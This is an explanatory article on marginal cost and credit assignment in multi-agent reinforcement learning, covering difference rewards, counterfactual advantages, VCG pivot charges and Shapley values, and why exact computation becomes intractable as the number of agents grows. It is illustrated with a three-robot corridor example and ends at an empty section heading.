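# Computing each agent's marginal cost in multi-agent reinforcement learning as the number of agents grows

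## What is an agent's marginal cost, and how is it defined exactly?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, programs that choose actions and learn from the results, share one environment. The environment responds to their combined actions, and the agents receive numerical rewards or incur numerical costs as a result. Examples include robots that use the same warehouse aisles and routers that send packets over the same network. An agent's marginal cost is the change in total cost caused by an action it took or by its presence. If the agents collect rewards instead of costs, the corresponding change in total reward is the agent's marginal contribution. The part of the marginal cost that falls on the other agents is the agent's external cost.

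People compute an agent's marginal cost for different reasons. Someone training the agents needs it as a signal, so that each agent learns from its own effect on the team rather than from the other agents' luck. An operator may want to charge each agent for the harm it does to the others. Agents that have incurred a joint cost may need a fair way to split it.

An agent's marginal cost cannot be computed from the team's total reward alone. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with an example in which two agents each toss a fair coin. In one system the team's reward is agent 1's toss, and in another it is agent 2's. The reward is 1 half of the time in both systems, so any calculation that uses only the distribution of rewards must return the same answer for both, although agent 1 fully determines the reward in the first system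 and has no effect on it in the second. The calculation needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the four standard definitions differ mostly in what the other agents do in that alternative.

### The Markov game

The usual setting is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of $n$ agents, a finite set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state. At every step, all the agents see the current state $s$ and choose their actions at the same time, forming a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. If each agent has $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ joint actions. "Markov" here means that the next state and the rewards depend on the current state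 and the joint action, not on anything earlier.

An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability with which it takes each action in each state. (Policies may also depend on the history of play, a complication that the definitions below do not need.) The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy $\pi$. Two linked functions then give the value of a situation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\big], \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

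The joint value function $Q$ is the expected total future reward when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow their policies from then on. $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the joint actions that the policies produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agents share one reward, they share one $Q$; otherwise each agent has its own.

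Below, $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of every agent except $i$, $(a_{-i}, b)$ denotes the joint action in which agent $i$ plays $b$ and the others play as before, and $r(s,a)$ denotes the expected immediate reward. A difference in $Q$ includes an action's later effects, which a difference in $r$ misses. If a robot parks in a doorway and delays no one at first, the difference in $r$ is zero, but the difference in $Q$ includes the queue that forms later.

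### Three robots and two corridors

A small example illustrates all four definitions. Three robots must cross a building at the same time, and each chooses corridor A or corridor B. Corridor A is short but narrow, so when $x$ robots use it, each needs $x$ minutes. Corridor B always takes 2.5 minutes. Cost is travel time, reward is minus travel time, and the game lasts one step, so $r$ and $Q$ are equal. There are $2^3 = 8$ joint actions, but the total cost depends only on how many robots take A.

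| Robots on A | Minutes for each robot on A | Minutes for each robot on B | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 9 |

Total travel time is lowest with one robot on A, but this arrangement doesn't last if each robot minimizes only its own travel time. A second robot can cut its journey from 2.5 minutes to 2 by switching from B to A. The last robot stays on B because its journey would take 3 minutes on A. The robots therefore settle at $x = 2$, where the total is half a minute above the optimum, because the switch saves the second robot half a minute but adds a full minute to the journey of the robot already on A.

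### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward it would have had if one agent had taken a default action $c_i$, or had been absent, while the others did exactly what they did:

$$D_i(s,a) = r(s,a) - r\big(s,(a_{-i}, c_i)\big).$$

The idea comes from research on "collectives" by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* calls it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. An early version, in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), sets to zero everything the agent affects and leaves the rest unchanged, loosely as if the agent "had never existed". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* warns that the zeroed states need not be consistent with the system's own dynamics. The subtracted term is a recalculation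 with one entry altered. It does not predict how the world would have gone without the agent, because the other agents would have responded to its absence.

The choice of default changes the marginal cost, sometimes by a lot. In the selfish outcome, two robots take A and the total is 6.5 minutes. If the default for one of those two is absence, the other robot on A needs only 1 minute and the robot on B still needs 2.5, for a total of 3.5. The marginal cost is then $6.5 - 3.5 = 3$ minutes, of which 2 are the robot's own and 1 is external. If the default is corridor B, the total falls only to 6 and the marginal cost is 0.5 minutes. Both figures are correct: the robot's journey adds 3 minutes to the total, 0.5 of which it would have saved by taking B instead of A. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) note in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that the choice of default action can be problematic.

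The ambiguity does less harm in training. If the same robot had taken B, its marginal cost would have been 2.5 with absence as the default and 0 with corridor B as the default. Under either default, A is half a minute worse than B. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves this generally for a shared reward. The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so it cancels when comparing two of that agent's actions. Any change in agent $i$'s action that raises $D_i$ therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount, and the game keeps the same pure equilibria (joint actions from which no agent gains by deviating alone). Robots that respond to the difference reward leave $x = 2$ and stop at $x = 1$, whatever the default.

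The shared reward also has this property, but it is noisy. In a large team, it changes mostly because of what other agents did, so an agent can hardly pick out its own effect. Subtracting what the others would have produced anyway leaves a cleaner signal.

### The aristocrat utility and the counterfactual advantage

One can avoid picking a default by averaging over everything the agent might have done. Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility compares the agent's actual action with its own average action, while the others again keep theirs:

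$$AU_i(s,a) = r(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, r\big(s,(a_{-i}, b)\big).$$

With the joint value function in place of the immediate reward, the same construction gives the counterfactual advantage:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i}, b)\big).$$

Castellini and colleagues present both versions and attribute the one with $Q$ to COMA, a widely used training algorithm. The sum runs only over agent $i$'s own actions, so for one robot in the corridors it has two terms.

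Suppose one of the two robots on A had tossed a coin to choose between the corridors. With the other robots where they are, A leads to a total of 6.5 minutes and B to 6, an average of 6.25, so choosing A was 0.25 minutes worse than the robot's average. If the robot instead chooses A nine times out of ten, the average rises to 6.45, and the same action with the same consequences is only 0.05 minutes worse. If it always chooses A, the difference is zero. The counterfactual advantage can't be used to charge an agent for the harm it causes, because it compares each action with the agent's own average behavior, and an agent that always takes the same harmful action would be charged nothing.

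Subtracting the average suits training very well because it can reduce noise without changing the expected direction of learning. Castellini and colleagues prove that this direction is unchanged. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities in a policy directly, multiplies the training signal by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. The average does not depend on which action agent $i$ took, so its expected effect on the update is the average times the gradient of the sum of all the agent's action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0, and so is the expected effect.

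The gain can be large. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert assigned an agent to each of many faulty measuring devices. Each agent decided whether to include its device, and the goal was to select devices whose errors cancel. With 100 agents, those that learned from the shared reward did poorly, and those that learned from the aristocrat utility did best. Their advantage over a simple greedy search grew with the size of the system, up to a factor of twenty at 1,000 devices. This is one stylised problem with very simple learners, but the agents differed only in the signal they learned from.

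The aristocrat utility has what Wolpert and Tumer call a self-consistency problem. Its formula contains the agent's current action probabilities, so once the agent starts to maximise it, those probabilities shift and the quantity being maximised is no longer the aristocrat utility of the new policy. Wolpert and Tumer work around this with a difference reward whose fixed default is close to the average action. The default can even be an "illegal" action, such as a third of each of three moves. In their experiments with a crowding problem, this almost always beat using the agent's absence as the default.

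### The pivot charge

Both quantities so far freeze the other agents. The pivot charge is the external cost of an agent's presence when the others may re-optimise without it. Let $v_j(o)$ be the value of outcome $o$ to agent $j$, and let $o^*$ be the outcome with the highest total value for everybody. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the charge as

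$$p_i = \max_{o} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(o) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(o^*),$$

the best total that the others could reach without agent $i$, minus what they get with it. This is the payment in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a procedure in which the agents report their values, a central authority picks the outcome that is best according to the reports, and each agent pays for the harm its participation does to the rest.

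At the optimum of the corridor example, one robot uses A and the other two spend a total of 5 minutes on B. If the robot on A is removed and the others keep their routes, they still spend 5 minutes, so its external cost is zero. If the others can re-optimise, one of them moves to A and their total drops to $1 + 2.5 = 3.5$ minutes, so the pivot charge is $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ minutes. The robot on A slows nobody down, but it is charged for occupying a place that another robot could have used. Each robot on B is charged nothing, because the others could do no better without it.

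The charge brings the robot on A to $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ minutes, the same as the others, so no other robot would gain by taking its place. More importantly, an agent gains nothing by lying. Its value minus its charge equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus a term that its report cannot affect, so the agent does best when the authority maximises the true total.

Suppose the robots differ in urgency, so that a minute costs them 3, 2 and 1 units of money. The most urgent robot gets corridor A and pays $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ units, which is the 1.5 minutes it saves priced at the rate of the next most urgent robot. This is a second-price auction, which Ng and colleagues give as a special case of VCG. If the middle robot claimed a rate of 4, it would win corridor A, pay $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ units and bear a total cost of 6.5. If it reports its true rate, it stays on B at a cost of 5.

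*The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) applies VCG to an electricity market that decides whose load the grid serves when it cannot serve everyone. The calculation takes $N + 1$ optimisations, one with all $N$ participants and one with each participant left out. The paper uses VCG as a benchmark for truthful bidding and not as the operating payment rule, partly because VCG may run a deficit.

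### The Shapley value

Neither freezing the others nor letting them re-optimise produces shares that reliably add up to the total. The Shapley value does. It is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the agents could join the team. A coalition $C$ is a subset of the agents considered as if it acted alone, and $v(C)$ is its value. For $n$ agents, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, define it as a weighted sum over the coalitions that agent $i$ could join:

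$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} w_C\,\big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big], \qquad w_C = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|C|}}.$$

The weight $w_C$ is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before agent $i$. Agent $i$ is equally likely to join in any of the $n$ positions, and the binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of the same size as $C$ that could precede it. Ding and colleagues list the properties that make the Shapley value suitable for dividing a team's reward: an agent that never contributes gets nothing, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and the shares sum to the value of the whole team.

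In the corridors, the lowest possible cost is 1 minute for one robot, 3.5 minutes for two and 6 minutes for three. The first robot to arrive adds 1 minute, and the second and third add 2.5 minutes each. Each robot is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley cost is $(1 + 2.5 + 2.5)/3 = 2$ minutes, whichever corridor it uses.

| At the optimum, in minutes | Robot on A | Each robot on B | Sum over three robots |
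|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost of presence, others frozen | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Marginal cost of presence, others re-optimise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| of which pivot charge | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley cost | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The frozen figures sum to 6 here only because no two robots share corridor A. At the selfish outcome, with absence as the default, the figures are 3, 3 and 2.5 minutes, which sum to 8.5, while the real total is 6.5. The figure for each robot on A includes both the minute of delay it suffers and the minute it causes, so the sum counts the delay twice.

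The Shapley value also depends on an assumption about behaviour that is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of $v(C)$. The calculation above assumes that every coalition chooses its best routes. Garrido-Merchán uses another version, in which the members of a coalition keep the actions they actually took and everyone else takes the default. The difference reward is then the term of the Shapley sum in which agent $i$ joins last, with weight $1/n$. For the selfish outcome, this version assigns 2 minutes to each robot on A and 2.5 to the robot on B, which add up to the required total of 6.5.

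A payment rule that divides value fairly can still reward sellers for misreporting their costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) simulates a market in which one buyer acquires data from three sellers who report their own costs. A seller with a true cost factor of 5 earned most by reporting 8 under Shapley value payments and 9 under leave-one-out payments, which equal the buyer's loss of performance when the seller drops out. The leave-one-out rule re-optimises the market without the seller, but it fails to make truthful reporting the best choice because it omits the change in the other sellers' costs, which the VCG payment includes.

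### Is the VCG payment a difference reward?

In a monograph that serves as a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán asserts that the VCG transfer and the difference reward are "the same formula serving two purposes" when the default action is absence. The two are alike in that each gives an agent the team's total minus a term the agent cannot influence. This is why the VCG transfer encourages honest reports and the difference reward leaves a cooperative team's incentives intact. Wolpert and Tumer had earlier called the difference reward with a null default "closely related" to the economists' technique of making agents bear their externalities.

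But the formulas differ in what the other agents do when agent $i$ is removed. In the monograph, the first term of the VCG transfer is the others' value with agent $i$ removed and "the rest free to reorganise", while the difference reward uses $a_{-i}$, the actions the others actually took. In the corridors, the external cost is 1.5 minutes under the VCG formula and zero under the difference reward.

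In Garrido-Merchán's auction example, the charge also depends on whether the others' allocations are recomputed when a bidder is removed. One bidder values item A at 6, a second values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at 0. The first two win. Without the first bidder, the best allocation would give both items to the third for a value of 9. The others now get 5, so the first bidder pays 4. If the others' allocations are held fixed instead, they get 5 with or without the first bidder, and the charge is zero. The monograph sorts its correspondences into identities, exact reductions and structural analogies, and this one belongs with the analogies.

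An agent's marginal cost with re-optimisation is always at least as high as without it, because the others can keep their behaviour unchanged when they re-optimise, so re-optimising never raises their cost. The two marginal costs are equal only when the others could do no better than carry on as before, as with the robots on B. Fan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that help others, showing that the VCG payment to a seller of data is at most the seller's contribution with all the other entries of the allocation unchanged. Using difference rewards as prices would therefore undercharge agents for harm and overpay them for help.

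Such prices would also give agents a reason to lie. When agents act simultaneously, the others' actions do not depend on agent $i$'s action, so subtracting a term computed from them is harmless. In a mechanism, the central authority assigns everyone's place after reading the reports, so the others' "frozen" places depend on agent $i$'s report. If the charge is computed with the others frozen, the robot on corridor A pays nothing. The robot whose minute costs 2 units could then claim that its minute costs 4, take corridor A for free and cut its cost from 5 units to 2, while the robot in the greatest hurry takes the slow corridor.

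## Why does the exact calculation become intractable?

Three robots that each choose between two corridors have 8 joint actions, few enough to work out every version of their marginal costs by hand. Eight agents with twenty actions each have $20^8$, or 25.6 billion, joint actions. At that size, some versions of marginal cost still take very little computation, while others take more evaluations than there are joint actions.

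### Counting the evaluations

Suppose we already know the joint value function $Q$, including its values for teams with agents missing. One evaluation of $Q$ means looking up the value of one joint action in one state.

Computing the difference rewards of all eight agents takes 9 evaluations, one for the joint action that occurred and one per agent with that agent's action replaced by its default. Counterfactual advantages require evaluating the 19 actions that each agent did not take, so they take $1 + 8 \times 19 = 153$ evaluations. Both counts grow only linearly with the number of agents, because each calculation holds the other agents' actions fixed.

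The trouble starts when the others' actions vary. An agent that moves at the same time as the others may need to know how good its action $b$ is on average, over everything they might do:

$$\bar Q_i(s,b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i},b)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ gives the probability of each combination of the others' actions. Seven other agents with 20 actions each have $20^7$ combinations, so this one average has 1.28 billion terms.

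Computing pivot charges requires searching for the best joint action instead of taking the average. With all eight agents present, the search covers $20^8$, or 25.6 billion, joint actions. The eight searches that each leave out one agent cover $20^7$ joint actions apiece. Together they add 10.24 billion, for a total of 35.84 billion.

For Shapley values there are $2^8 = 256$ coalitions, and a coalition of $k$ agents has $20^k$ joint actions to search. By the binomial theorem,

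$$\sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{8}{k} 20^k = (1+20)^8 = 21^8 \approx 37.8 \text{ billion}.$$

Each agent is either absent or takes one of its twenty actions, so eight agents require 21^8, or about 37.8 billion, evaluations. The full team alone accounts for 25.6 billion of these, so the number of coalitions matters much less than the number of joint actions. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the Shapley value, members keep the actions they actually took, so each coalition needs one evaluation and the total falls to 256. That total still doubles with each added agent and reaches about 1.1 trillion for forty agents.

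| Quantity | Evaluations | 3 robots, 2 corridors | 8 agents, 20 actions | 10 agents, 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards, all agents | $n+1$ | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Counterfactual advantages, all agents | $1+n(m-1)$ | 4 | 153 | 191 |
| Shapley values, actual actions | $2^n$ | 8 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Average value of one action | $m^{n-1}$ | 4 | 1.28 billion | 512 billion |
| Pivot charges, all agents | $m^n + n\,m^{n-1}$ | 20 | 35.8 billion | 15.4 trillion |
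| Shapley values, best actions | $(m+1)^n$ | 27 | 37.8 billion | 16.7 trillion |

At a million evaluations per second, computing the counterfactual advantages of eight agents takes less than a thousandth of a second, but computing their pivot charges takes ten hours. With ten agents, computing the pivot charges takes about half a year.

These counts are for a single decision. When the game has several steps, the value of a joint action depends on what the agents do afterwards, so a planner works backwards from the last step and finds the best joint action for every state at every step. With 100 states and 10 steps, the planner repeats the search 1,000 times, and the pivot charges of eight agents take 35.8 trillion evaluations, or more than a year. The planner can't reuse the team's plan for the searches with one agent missing, because the best future without that agent may be quite different.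 These figures also assume that all the agents see the state. If they have to commit to a sequence of actions in advance, the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and two steps give $20^{16}$ joint plans, about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$.

Even the small counts can require a lot of computation if each evaluation is a pass through a large neural network. *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier training signal, which rewards agents for influencing one another, takes an extremely large amount of computation. At every time step, it adds a number of network passes proportional to the number of agents times the number of actions, the same order as the 153 above.

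### The cheap versions need a joint value function too

The difference rewards require nine evaluations, eight of which are for joint actions that did not happen. In the corridors, one can calculate their values from the travel times. With a good simulator, one can rerun the moment with one action changed. Otherwise, the values have to come from a $Q$ learned from experience.

As a table, $Q$ has one entry for every combination of state and joint action. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the value function $V$, which has one entry per state. With eight agents, 20 actions per agent and 100 states, $Q$ has 2.56 trillion entries and $V$ has 100. But $V$ averages over the joint actions, so it can't be used to recover what any one agent's action contributed.

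A neural network does not have to store the table. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) trains critics that take every agent's action as input, and this input grows only linearly with the number of agents. However, the number of different inputs the critic must get right still grows as $m^n$. Lee and colleagues argue that accurate learning therefore takes exponentially more samples, since a critic needs many examples of every combination. They give this as a reason to do without a critic but do not measure it, and it does not hold in general, because a network can extrapolate from the combinations in its data to the rest if rewards follow a regular pattern.

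The subtraction also requires data about actions the agents rarely take. Agents generate experience by following their policies, so as training makes those policies more deterministic, they try the alternatives less often. A robot that has settled on corridor A produces almost no evidence about what would have happened had it taken corridor B.

### One good joint action among billions

If the rewards have no regularity to exploit, no learning method avoids this growth. Suppose that exactly one of the $m^n$ joint actions earns a reward of 1, all the others earn 0, and the learner has no information about which one earns the 1. Each failed trial rules out only the joint action tried, so the learner can do no better than work through a list written in advance. The rewarded joint action is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, so the probability of finding it within $t$ different trials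 is $t/m^n$. The search takes $(m^n+1)/2$ trials on average, or about 12.8 billion for eight agents with twenty actions each.

At almost every joint action in this game, all agents' marginal contributions are zero. At least one agent has a nonzero counterfactual advantage only at the rewarded joint action and at the 152 joint actions that differ from it in one agent's choice. A critic that always predicts zero would therefore have a tiny average error but miss every nonzero contribution.

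Real payoffs are seldom this extreme, but some do lack structure in the relevant sense: two drugs can each be safe and yet be toxic together. This is an example from Xu, Nguyen and Chang (2026), in *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification*, who prove a lower bound for noisy rewards. Their agents have to name the $K$ best joint actions with a probability of error of at most $\delta$. For each joint action $a$, the proof constructs a second game that differs from the first only in the average reward of $a$, shifted by just enough to change the correct answer. Only trials of $a$ itself can tell the two games apart, so the agents need a minimum number of trials of every joint action. If $\Delta_a$ is the size of the shift and the noise has variance 1, the expected total is at least

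$$2 \ln\!\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} \sum_{a} \frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, the sum has $m^n$ terms, one for each joint action. For shifts close to 1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 4.2 trials per joint action, or 109 billion trials for the eight agents. This exponential growth disappears when the reward has special structure, such as a sum of one term per agent.

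Xu and colleagues also ran their algorithms with three actions per agent and a fixed budget of 24,000 trials. With two or three agents, there were almost no errors. With five agents, and so 243 joint actions, the probability of a wrong answer was at most 0.07 when all the agents saw the same noisy reward, 0.98 when each agent got its own noisy reading and saw the others' actions, and 0.65 when each got its own reading but could not see the others' actions. Agents that saw the others' actions apparently did worse because their algorithm let any one of them mistakenly eliminate a joint action for all of them.

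Policy-gradient training has the same difficulty. Lowe and colleagues analyse $N$ agents that each choose 0 or 1 with probability one half, and that earn a reward of 1 if they all choose 1 and 0 otherwise. Each agent's update is proportional to the reward, so if any agent chooses 0, every agent's update is zero. A gradient estimated from one sample therefore points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is 1 in 256 for eight agents and about one in a million for twenty.

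The formal proposition by Lowe and colleagues describes a slightly different game, in which the agents also earn 1 if they all choose 0. The result fails for that game when every probability is one half, because the gradient terms favoring 1 and 0 cancel. The true gradient is then zero, so no direction is correct. The result does hold for the game used in the proof, which rewards the agents only when they all choose 1.

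Lowe and colleagues point out that the variance of the gradient estimate in this game shrinks as agents join. However, the expected gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation, and its ratio to the standard deviation is roughly $0.5^{N/2}$ for $N$ agents, or one sixteenth for eight.

Perfect credit assignment would help little. If each agent learned from its exact counterfactual advantage instead of the reward, an agent that was the only one to choose 0 would also receive a useful signal, because the team would have earned 1 had it chosen otherwise. There are $N$ such outcomes, so the probability of a useful sample would rise from $1/2^N$ to $(N+1)/2^N$. For twenty agents, that is still about 1 in 50,000.

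### Hard even when every payoff is known

Someone who knows all the payoffs needs no trials but may still be unable to find the best joint action in reasonable time. A small change to the corridor example shows this. In the original, a robot alone on corridor A takes 1 minute, and every pair of robots on A adds 2 minutes to the total, 1 for each robot. Now suppose there are many robots and only certain pairs delay each other, say because their crossing times overlap.

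Moving a robot from B to an empty A saves 1.5 minutes, and each conflicting pair on A adds 2 minutes. The best plan leaves no conflicting pair on A, because sending one of the two robots back to B adds 1.5 minutes and saves at least 2. The best plan is therefore to fill A with the largest possible group of robots in which no two delay each other. Finding such a group is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would also make it possible to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, which no one has managed to do. For thirty robots, a list of at most 435 conflicting pairs describes the whole game, but there are about a billion joint actions.

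The total cost here is a sum of terms that each depend on one or two agents. For games of this kind with two actions per agent, *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) establishes exactly when finding the best joint action is hard. The problem is trivial if every pair of agents has its highest combined payoff when both take action one, or if every pair does when both take action two. A standard minimum-cut algorithm solves it in polynomial time if, for every pair, the combined payoffs of the two outcomes in which the agents match add up to at least as much as those of the two in which they differ. This case covers agents that benefit from acting alike. The problem is NP-hard for all other families of payoffs, including those of robots that need to keep out of each other's way.

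Even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best joint action's value is NP-hard in general when agents have more than two actions each, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*. They tested max-sum, the message-passing method that learning algorithms commonly use to search for the best joint action, on random payoffs between all pairs of agents. It found the best joint action less often as the number of agents grew. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that some games have no pairwise form. It also explains that terms over larger groups of agents can express more games but make the search even harder.

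There is no shortcut to the marginal cost with re-optimisation that avoids this search. Let $C_k$ be the lowest cost that the first $k$ agents can reach, with $C_0 = 0$. Then

$$C_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (C_k - C_{k-1}),$$

and each term is the marginal cost of one agent's presence. A fast method for such marginal costs would therefore give the optimum after $n$ uses, so in general the marginal cost is as hard to compute as the optimum itself.

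Shapley values can be hard to compute even when finding a coalition's value requires no search, only addition. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou studied weighted majority games in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (1994). In these games, each agent has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its weights add up to more than a quota and 0 otherwise. An agent's Shapley value is the share of joining orders in which its arrival lifts the total over the quota. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing this value, which requires counting those orders, is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The result is about the worst case and depends on large weights. When the weights are small whole numbers, one can count the orders quickly by tallying how many coalitions reach each total.

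Partial observation makes planning even harder. An agent that can't see the whole state must choose actions based on what it has observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If an agent makes one of two observations before each of three actions, it can face $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ histories. A policy picks one of, say, twenty actions for each history, so there are $20^{14}$ possible policies, more than a billion billion. With ten steps instead of three, a single agent has $20^{2046}$ possible policies.

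*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that deciding whether such a team can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-hard problems this is only widely believed. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

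The proof encodes a tiling puzzle as a planning problem. The environment picks two squares of a grid at random and tells each agent the location of one square, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents need policies that together define a valid tiling of the entire grid, which is exponentially larger than the description of the game.

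This result holds with only two agents, so the hardness comes from the agents' separate information, not their number. It applies to plans with fewer steps than the game has states. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, Bernstein and colleagues' proof requires three agents. If, in addition, no agent affects what the others observe or how their parts of the state change, the problem drops to NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). A single agent that sees the state can plan in polynomial time. Computing pivot charges involves the full difficulty of planning for a team, because it requires finding the best plan for the whole team and for every team with one agent missing.

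### V-learning: an equilibrium without the joint actions

Jin and colleagues prove that agents can learn to play a game they don't know in advance, with any number of participants, in a number of trials that depends on the size of the largest action set, not on the product of the sizes of all the agents' action sets. This doesn't contradict the results above, because their algorithm, V-learning, never estimates $Q$.

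Each agent runs V-learning independently. For every state and step, the agent keeps an estimate $V$ of its own future reward, a count of its visits and a policy over its own actions. After taking an action, it receives a reward $r$, sees the next state $s'$ and updates its estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V(s) + \alpha_t\,\big(r + V(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

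Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $t$ is the number of visits so far, and $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. The agent then passes the result to an adversarial bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change in any way. It treats the other agents as part of those changing payoffs. It uses samples from play to estimate only how well each of the agent's own twenty actions has been doing, instead of summing over 1.28 billion combinations.

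The agents end up at a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint policy, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, in which no agent gains by ignoring the signal and switching to its own strategy. To get within $\varepsilon$ of one, V-learning takes on the order of $H^5 S A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions of any agent. With a different bandit algorithm, V-learning reaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by departing from the action the signal recommends to it, but $A^2$ replaces $A$ in the number of episodes. For the best earlier method that Jin and colleagues cite, the number of episodes grows with the product of all the agents' numbers of actions. With eight agents and 20 actions each, that product is 25.6 billion, whereas the corresponding factor for V-learning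 is 20 for a coarse correlated equilibrium and 400 for a correlated equilibrium.

The shared signal is essential because without it the agents randomise independently, as in a Nash equilibrium. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) reports that approximating a Nash equilibrium takes a number of samples exponential in the number of agents in the worst case, even in single-step games. V-learning is also limited because the agents carry out a mixture of their past policies, which depends on the shared signal and on the states they have passed through. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) gives a method that removes the dependence on past states, with policies that vary only with the current state and the time step. It also shows that if the policies cannot vary with time, the problem is intractable even for two agents.

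An equilibrium need not be good for the team. In the game where only one joint action earns a reward, any joint action that differs from it in two or more agents' choices is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own choice. V-learning can therefore meet its guarantee in this game without any agent ever earning a reward, so the guarantee does not conflict with the lower bound.

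In the three-robot example, even a shared signal can't sustain the optimal total of 6 minutes, which has one robot on A. The best signal sends one robot to A a third of the time and two robots the rest of the time, choosing the robots at random. A robot sent to B then expects 2.5 minutes on either corridor, so it has no reason to disobey. The average total is $6\tfrac{1}{3}$ minutes, the lowest of any correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. The worst equilibria average 7.5 minutes. V-learning's guarantee covers this whole range, so it does not ensure a total near the lower end.

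There is also no efficient way to find the better equilibria in general. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, prove that in games with many players and a compact description, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total reward than the worst one. Their proof takes a game whose best joint action is hard to find and gives every player one extra action. The players are in a poor equilibrium if they all take the extra action. A better equilibrium exists only if the original game has a joint action whose total reward is above a chosen target, so finding any improvement would solve the original problem. The result extends to approximate equilibria, which are what V-learning produces. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) shows that in games that unfold over several moves, finding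 the best such equilibrium is NP-hard even with only two players, if there are chance events.

One could estimate pivot charges by running V-learning once with all the agents and once with each agent left out, but the estimates can be far off because this replaces the two optima in the definition with two equilibria. Suppose the three robots settle with two on A and one on B. If one of the robots on A leaves, the other two both end up on A, where they take 2 minutes each, because A is faster for each of them whatever the other does. Together they take 4.5 minutes with the third robot present and 4 without it, so the calculation charges the robot that left half a minute. It charges the other robot on A the same and the robot on B nothing. The true pivot charges are 1.5 minutes for the one robot that uses A at the optimum and zero for the other two.

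## Which structures keep the exact calculation cheap?

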